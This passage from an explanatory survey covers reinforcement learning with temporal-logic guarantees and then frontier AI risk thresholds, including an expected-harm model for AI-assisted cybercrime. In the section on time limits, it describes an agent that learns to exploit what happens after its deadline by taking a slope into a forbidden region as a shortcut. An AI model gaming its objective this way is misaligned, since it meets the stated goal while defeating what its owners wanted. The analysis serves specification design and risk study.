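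Discounting also distorts goals over finite runs. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a single reward of 1 at the end of a successful run. If every run has the same length, discounting shrinks all scores equally, so the ranking of policies stays correct. If runs stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, discounting favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds at step 10 in 95% of runs scores 0.86, while one that always succeeds at step 30 scores 0.74. The simplest remedy is not to discount. Otherwise, keeping the distortion below 0.01 over runs of up to 1,000 steps requires a discount factor of at least 0.99999.

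A third kind of reward uses robustness, the STL margin. It gives the agent feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer to its goal, which speeds up learning. But Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a random environment such a reward can favor large margins over certain satisfaction. Suppose one policy always satisfies the goal with a margin of 0.1, and another satisfies it with a margin of 1 in 90% of runs and narrowly violates it in the rest. Their average margins are 0.1 and about 0.9, so the agent learns the second policy.

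Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that the satisfaction probability is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score, if runs that break the rule never score above zero. If the highest score is 1, this guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 90% for the second policy but only 10% for the first, which never fails. A designer can use the bound to confirm that a policy is good, but not to choose between policies.

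### Rewards that match the satisfaction probability

Hahn and colleagues changed the reward so that the number of rounds no longer matters. Each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when a run ends this way. A robot that completes rounds forever is certain to end successfully eventually, however slowly it goes. The long loop therefore has an expected reward of 1 and the gate 0.8, which are their probabilities of satisfying the goal.

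The slippery loop's score is too high because a run may end successfully before the robot slides into C. The score is 0.91 at ζ = 0.9, 0.50 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.01 at ζ = 0.9999. If the long loop is closed, the gate is the best remaining route, but the slippery loop scores higher at ζ = 0.9. Hahn and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold for ζ above which the highest-scoring policy also has the highest satisfaction probability. Here 1 − ζ must be below about 4%, roughly four times the chance of slipping on a round. If that chance were 0.01%, 1 − ζ would have to be below 0.04%. When some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ gives the right ranking in theory.

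Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect with two discount factors. The agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state, and the discount factor is γ_B there and γ everywhere else. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ almost 1, n accepting visits bring a total of about 1 − 0.99^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. This requires γ to be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. At γ = 0.99999, the long loop scores 0.99 and the gate 0.80. If both factors are 0.99, the scores are about 0.1 and 0.4, and the agent again chooses the gate.

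Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, as both factors approach 1 in this way, each policy's score approaches its satisfaction probability, and that beyond some threshold the policy with the best score also has the highest satisfaction probability. They keep a discount because learning without one can get stuck. Their method, Q-learning, stores an estimate for every state and action and moves it towards the reward plus the best estimate in the next state. Without a discount, if every estimate starts at 1, the estimates stay at 1 in any region where the agent can circle forever, even if the region contains no accepting state.

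*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) presents a third scheme. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022), Yang, Littman and Carbin classify all three as objectives that match LTL only in the limit.

The weakness of these results is that the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so nobody can confirm in advance that a chosen setting lies above it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls the existing guarantees impractical for this reason and says the algorithms need too much data.

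### A robot on a slippery grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on a simulated robot in a grid of 20 cells. The robot moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways with probability 0.2. It had to settle forever in a cell marked a or b and never enter a cell marked c. The automaton had four states, which gave 80 pairs of cell and automaton state. The robot trained for 100,000 runs of 100 steps.

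From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell carries a 20% risk of entering a c cell. The trained robot took a longer route that reaches safety with probability 1. Its estimates of the satisfaction probability were accurate except in two cells next to danger, where each run either succeeds or fails completely, so the average settles slowly. In a second test, a robot had to check on a baby, return to its charger and call an adult if the baby woke. The formula for this task needed an automaton with 47 states, which gave 940 pairs.

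Training took up to ten million steps for a world of 20 cells, where the rarest slip happens one time in ten. Hahn and colleagues studied the harder case of misleading early rewards. Their agent chose between two chains of states, one with many accepting transitions that leads to permanent failure and one with no accepting transitions that leads to permanent success. After 20,000 runs with a low ζ, the agent rated the chains equally and chose at random, so its satisfaction probability was 0.5. The probability jumped to 1 only once ζ was close to 1, although in theory any ζ should produce the correct ranking.

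### Goals that finite data can't teach

Yang and colleagues asked which formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Within a limited number of steps, the agent must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of steps may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

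They prove that this is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a path satisfies it. "Stay out of C for 100 steps" is finitary. "Reach A eventually" and "never enter C" are not, because a path that hasn't yet reached A or entered C may still do so.

The patrol robot might choose between two actions to repeat at every step, one that never slips into C and one that slips with probability 10^−6. Over an unlimited run, their probabilities of avoiding C are 1 and 0. Over 1,000 steps, they are 1 and 0.999. A tester who tries the second action a million times has a 37% chance of seeing no slip. More trials would distinguish these two actions, but no fixed number is enough for every such pair, because the slip probability could be 10^−9 or 10^−12.

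The proof uses two environments that look identical until a rare event happens. The agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p at each step and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Until it leaves g, the agent can only guess which environment it is in, and its guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two. The chance of not leaving g in N steps is (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of a wrong policy below δ, the agent therefore needs

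½ × (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 10^−6 and δ = 5%, this is about 2.3 million steps, and the number grows without limit as p approaches zero. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. The argument holds even if the agent can try any action in any state, as in a simulator.

They also ran several published algorithms on these environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

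The theorem concerns the worst case over all environments, so an agent may still learn an unlimited goal quickly where slips are either common or impossible, but it can't verify that it has. The same limit applies to testing a finished policy. Three million steps without a slip show, at 95% confidence, that the slip probability is at most 10^−6 per step, but a policy within that bound could still be certain to fail over an unlimited run.

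### Knowing something about the environment

One way round the theorem is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. If that minimum is 1%, an agent that tries an action 299 times without a slip can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never slips. This is the zero-failure rule, but the added assumption lets it support a claim about an unlimited run. The assumption is reasonable for a communication protocol with known random choices, but hard to defend for wheels on a wet floor, where a slip can be as rare as the conditions that cause it.

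*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, relies instead on the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly the number of steps after which a finite path has, with high probability, settled into the behaviour it will repeat forever. The data the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the recurrence time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. If the probability of a slip is 10^−6 at each step, a path takes about three million steps to have a 95% chance of having slipped, so the recurrence time is in the millions. Engineers who assume a recurrence time of 10,000 steps would be ignoring such slips.

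Another option is to report whatever accuracy the data allow. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm that returns a policy and its ε when time runs out, though the ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Guarantees in the limit

A guarantee can also set no deadline for learning and require only that the agent eventually be right. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for goals of the form "reach a target", to which other LTL goals reduce. For the patrol, the target is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

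At stage k, their algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability in the environment is 1/2^k. It then collects enough data that, if the guess is right, the stage has at most a 1/2^k chance of failing to find a policy within 1/2^k of the best. The guesses eventually fall below the true minimum. Only finitely many policies take one fixed action in each state, so there is a positive gap between the best and the second best, and once 1/2^k is smaller than that gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

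The agent can't tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the gap and on the smallest transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap, but for 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in whole percentages, that limit is only about 10^−98, which corresponds to stage 326. In tests on nine standard problems, the algorithm's policies stopped improving much earlier, at a median of stage 2. On one of these problems, its upper and lower limits on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found a good policy, so it could not confirm until then that the policy was good.

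Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, obtain a guarantee in the limit without estimating transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, their method stores on the order of 10,000 numbers instead of 10 million. It also needed far fewer samples in tests. The proof assumes that the agent can't circle forever before it reaches a final state. A patrol robot circles by design, so engineers would first have to merge each region where it can stay forever into a single state. To do that, they must know which slips are possible, and finite data can't establish this.

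### Finite goals and fresh runs

Adalat and colleagues consider only goals that are decided within a fixed horizon. Their automaton reads the whole run and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the run satisfied the formula, so without discounting, the average reward per run equals the satisfaction probability. After training, they freeze the policies and count successes in n fresh runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the true satisfaction probability is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one, the same allowance for sampling error as in the lane-keeping study. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. The requirement is certified if the whole interval lies above the required probability, and the result is inconclusive if the interval contains it.

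They tested this on eight games in which several agents learn at once, each with its own goal. The table shows three of them, with averages over five separate training runs:

| Game | Required probability | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (cooperate repeatedly) | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.957 to 1.000 |
| Coins (collect one's own coin first) | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.460 to 0.546 |
| Commons (get an apple without being zapped) | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.774 to 0.860 |

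The first two meet their requirements and the third is inconclusive. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether each of the five sets of policies would have passed, and a certificate applies to only one set.

The formula uses more runs than necessary when the required success rate is high. To certify a 99% success rate, it needs about 18,400 successful runs, while the zero-failure rule needs 299.

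A certificate for one agent also depends on what the others do. In the commons game, further training showed that agents could still change strategy to raise their own success rates, by a total of about 0.21. If one of them did so after the test, the test runs would no longer come from the system's current distribution.

### Choosing a time limit

The theorem implies that the time limit in a specification needs as much thought as the probability. The next table shows what different limits mean for "avoid C with probability at least 99%", tested with 299 full-length runs.

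| Time limit in steps | Probability of avoiding C with a slip chance of 10^−6 per step | Highest slip chance per step that meets 99% | Total steps in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 10^−5 | 299,000 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 10^−7 | 30 million |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 10^−9 | 3 billion |
| None | 0 | 0 | No finite number |

The limit should come from how people will use the system, such as the time between inspections or battery charges. If staff inspect the robot every evening and one step takes a second, a limit of 100,000 steps covers about 28 hours. The test then takes almost a year on one robot, or about five weeks on ten. A developer who finds this too long might shorten the limit to 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes. The robot with a 10^−6 slip chance would then pass easily, even though about one such robot in twelve would enter C on any given day.

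"Forever" and "eventually" also need time limits. "Visit A infinitely often" doesn't constrain any finite stretch of time, so a robot that visits A once a year satisfies it. "Visit A at least once in every 50 steps, for 100,000 steps" is finitary and probably closer to what the owner wanted. This specification would be enormous in plain LTL, where even "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, but languages with explicit time bounds keep it short.

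An agent trained with a time limit can also learn to ignore what happens afterwards. A robot that must stay out of C for 100,000 steps has no reason to avoid a slope that will carry it into C at step 100,001, and if it knows the remaining time, it can learn to use such a slope as a shortcut. The specification can rule this out by also requiring the run to end in a safe place, such as the charging dock.

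The discount factor also sets a time limit, whether or not the designer intends one. At γ = 0.99, a reward counts for 37% of its value if it is 100 steps away and 0.004% if it is 1,000 steps away. An agent trained with that setting has little reason to avoid a danger 1,000 steps ahead, even if its specification covers 100,000 steps.

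## Frontier AI: thresholds for catastrophic harm

The owner of a patrol robot can choose a time limit and test the robot for that long. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can't do this for the harms that worry them most, because counting large cyberattacks or biological attacks would mean letting them happen. Instead, they publish thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn these promises into numbers that outsiders can compare and audit.

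### What the thresholds measure

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, in terms of its probability and severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that frontier developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. The wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies shows the pattern:

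| Company and subject | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("High" level) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | The model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm, with no amount |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them | Ability |
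| OpenAI, automated AI research | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speed |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Speed |

Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. It put off the decision in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026.

Some companies put a number on severity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the policies of twelve companies. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept, and none of the twelve stated its tolerance as a combination of severity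 and probability.

Later company documents keep the same approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still built on capability levels. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on its own evaluations and expert judgement, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

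Like the twelve company policies, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the state laws in California and New York set no numeric limit on the probability of a catastrophe or on expected harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU code requires developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but lets them express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but don't limit its probability. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own policy, but not for exceeding a limit common to all developers.

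### Expected harm per year

Anterola and colleagues propose expected yearly harm as the common unit for misuse. For each kind of attack, let N be the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm per success. With subscript 1 for a world with the AI model and 0 for a world without it,

extra harm = s × the sum over kinds of attack of (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀).

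The factor s depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service. It is 2 if the weights are open, so that anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and almost 0 if only the developer's staff can use it.

Their cyber example starts from an estimate by other researchers that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

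16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

For ransomware against large companies, the model adds 5,000 attempts to the existing 50,000. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is $12 billion.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra harm if anyone can use the model |
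|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
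| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Open weights would double the total to $135.8 billion, while safety filters would reduce it to $39.3 billion and restricting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. Only vetted access and internal use meet the benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from SB 53. To meet it under public access, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its current level.

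### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues describe nearly all the inputs as their own illustrative estimates. Only the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate come from outside research, and they chose the ten rows to add up to that total. No measurements support the extra attempts or the release factors. Given the uncertainty about the baseline, the result for public access ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, so it always exceeds $1 billion. The result for vetted customers is much more fragile and would not hold if vetting worked about three times less well than they assume.

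The table applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If they used the model too and reached the same rates, the extra harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also ignores AI's benefits to defenders. If those benefits offset three quarters of the harm from the first four kinds of attack, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

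The total is also a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. Those four kinds of attack make up 73% of it, and their inputs don't depend on the simulated network attack. Under these assumptions, a model that failed every attempt at that test would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm, about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark, and the measured jump in ability adds only $18 billion. A limit set at the benchmark would therefore have ruled out public release well before Mythos Preview.

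SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the model's total covers a year of mostly small ones, a mismatch that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Their inputs can also be used to estimate how often AI would add a single incident above $1 billion, which is closer to the legal question. Only two kinds of attack, both elite, have an average harm above $1 billion per success. The model estimates that AI adds 1.2 attempts a year of one kind, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 of the other, each with a 0.1% chance. If every success caused exactly its average harm, AI would add one such incident about every 380 years.

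That figure is no more reliable than the $67.9 billion, because the same table implies about seven such incidents a year without AI, which seems far too many. But the comparison shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure, since the same model could be 68 times over one limit and well within another.

### A threshold that doesn't need the dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold as the cyber limit. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). They say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

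The rule is easy to audit, and it would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 tries, as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but the company had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

The rule requires the lower Clopper–Pearson limit on the completion rate to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, but a single completion is enough to put the limit above zero. Failing to detect a capable model is more worrying. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten tries, and ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 26%. The completion rate also rises with the computing budget, so an attacker with a larger budget than the testers could succeed where the test found nothing.

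Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research, which a developer would cross if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview's announcement, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. The threshold is numerical and has a published formula, but it does not include an estimate of harm.

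### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths and injuries instead of dollars, but choose not to put numbers in it. For cybercrime, analysts can use breach reports to correct their estimates of any of the three factors. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a whole attack, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each factor, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

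Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because no test is hard enough for current models, validated by outsiders and able to cover an attack from start to finish all at once. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, while the hardest stages involve physical work and skills learned in a laboratory. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so if the planning stage already succeeded half the time, perfect advice on planning could at most double the probability of the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools are making the other stages easier, so those stages may limit the risk less in future.

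Anthropic has run trials that measure how much a model improves people's plans. It reported improvements of 1.82 and 1.97 times for two successive models, against a warning level of 2. It gave no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the second model's true improvement was above or below 2. Even an exact ratio wouldn't determine the risk, because doubling the chance of success could be trivial or disastrous, depending on the chance without AI, which is unknown.

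### Arguments over numeric limits

The main argument for numeric limits, made by Stelling and colleagues, is that a stated tolerance lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards. OpenAI's policy, and the version of Anthropic's that they assessed, allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly against competitors' practice. Ziosi and colleagues point out that if every company accepts a small increase in risk over its rivals, the total risk can rise without any company exceeding its limit. An absolute limit would prevent this. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

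Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, favour quantitative models for similar reasons. A common scale would let regulators compare AI with other dangers and measure the effect of a safeguard. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the most detailed account of the obstacles.

The first is the lack of an accident record. Aviation regulators could start from past crashes, but the catastrophes at issue here have not happened. Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can show an untested risk model to be valid, and that waiting for the evidence would defeat the model's purpose. They propose testing its parts, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. This would improve individual inputs, but their product also depends on how they are related, and ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be linked.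 Most current risk models assume the inputs are independent, although an AI system that writes better malware is probably also better at avoiding detection.

A risk model usually describes one route of attack against fixed defences, but real attackers switch routes and defenders repair weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating the models whenever a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears. They also warn that models covering only some routes may give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it stays within the limit.

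Critics also object that a number can look more certain than it is. Anterola and colleagues publish two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds, 60% from a simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying experts' estimates for each step, and do not explain the difference. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models, because models that give different estimates of a risk may still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. This is a good reply when the aim is to choose between safeguards, but deciding whether a system is below a limit depends on the size of the risk.

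Finally, expected harm treats a rare catastrophe like many small losses. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. Most people would want a much stricter limit on the second. A regulator could use a tail measure such as CVaR, or set a separate limit on how often incidents above a given size may occur. That separate limit would match the wording of SB 53 better than a yearly total, but it depends on the rarest events, for which the evidence is weakest.

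Ziosi and colleagues do not argue for or against numeric limits. They list as open problems how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms and how to present estimates without hiding uncertainty. They also doubt that some harms, such as discrimination, can be expressed as a number.

Someone independent also needs to check the inputs used to apply a limit. In the cyber example, a developer that assumed 10% more phishing attempts instead of 20% would halve the estimated harm from phishing without changing its model. Jackson and colleagues recommend that developers build the basic risk models, that outside evaluators challenge them with their own information, and that no organisation audit a developer it also advises. In aviation, the FAA, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides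 whether the model has crossed it.
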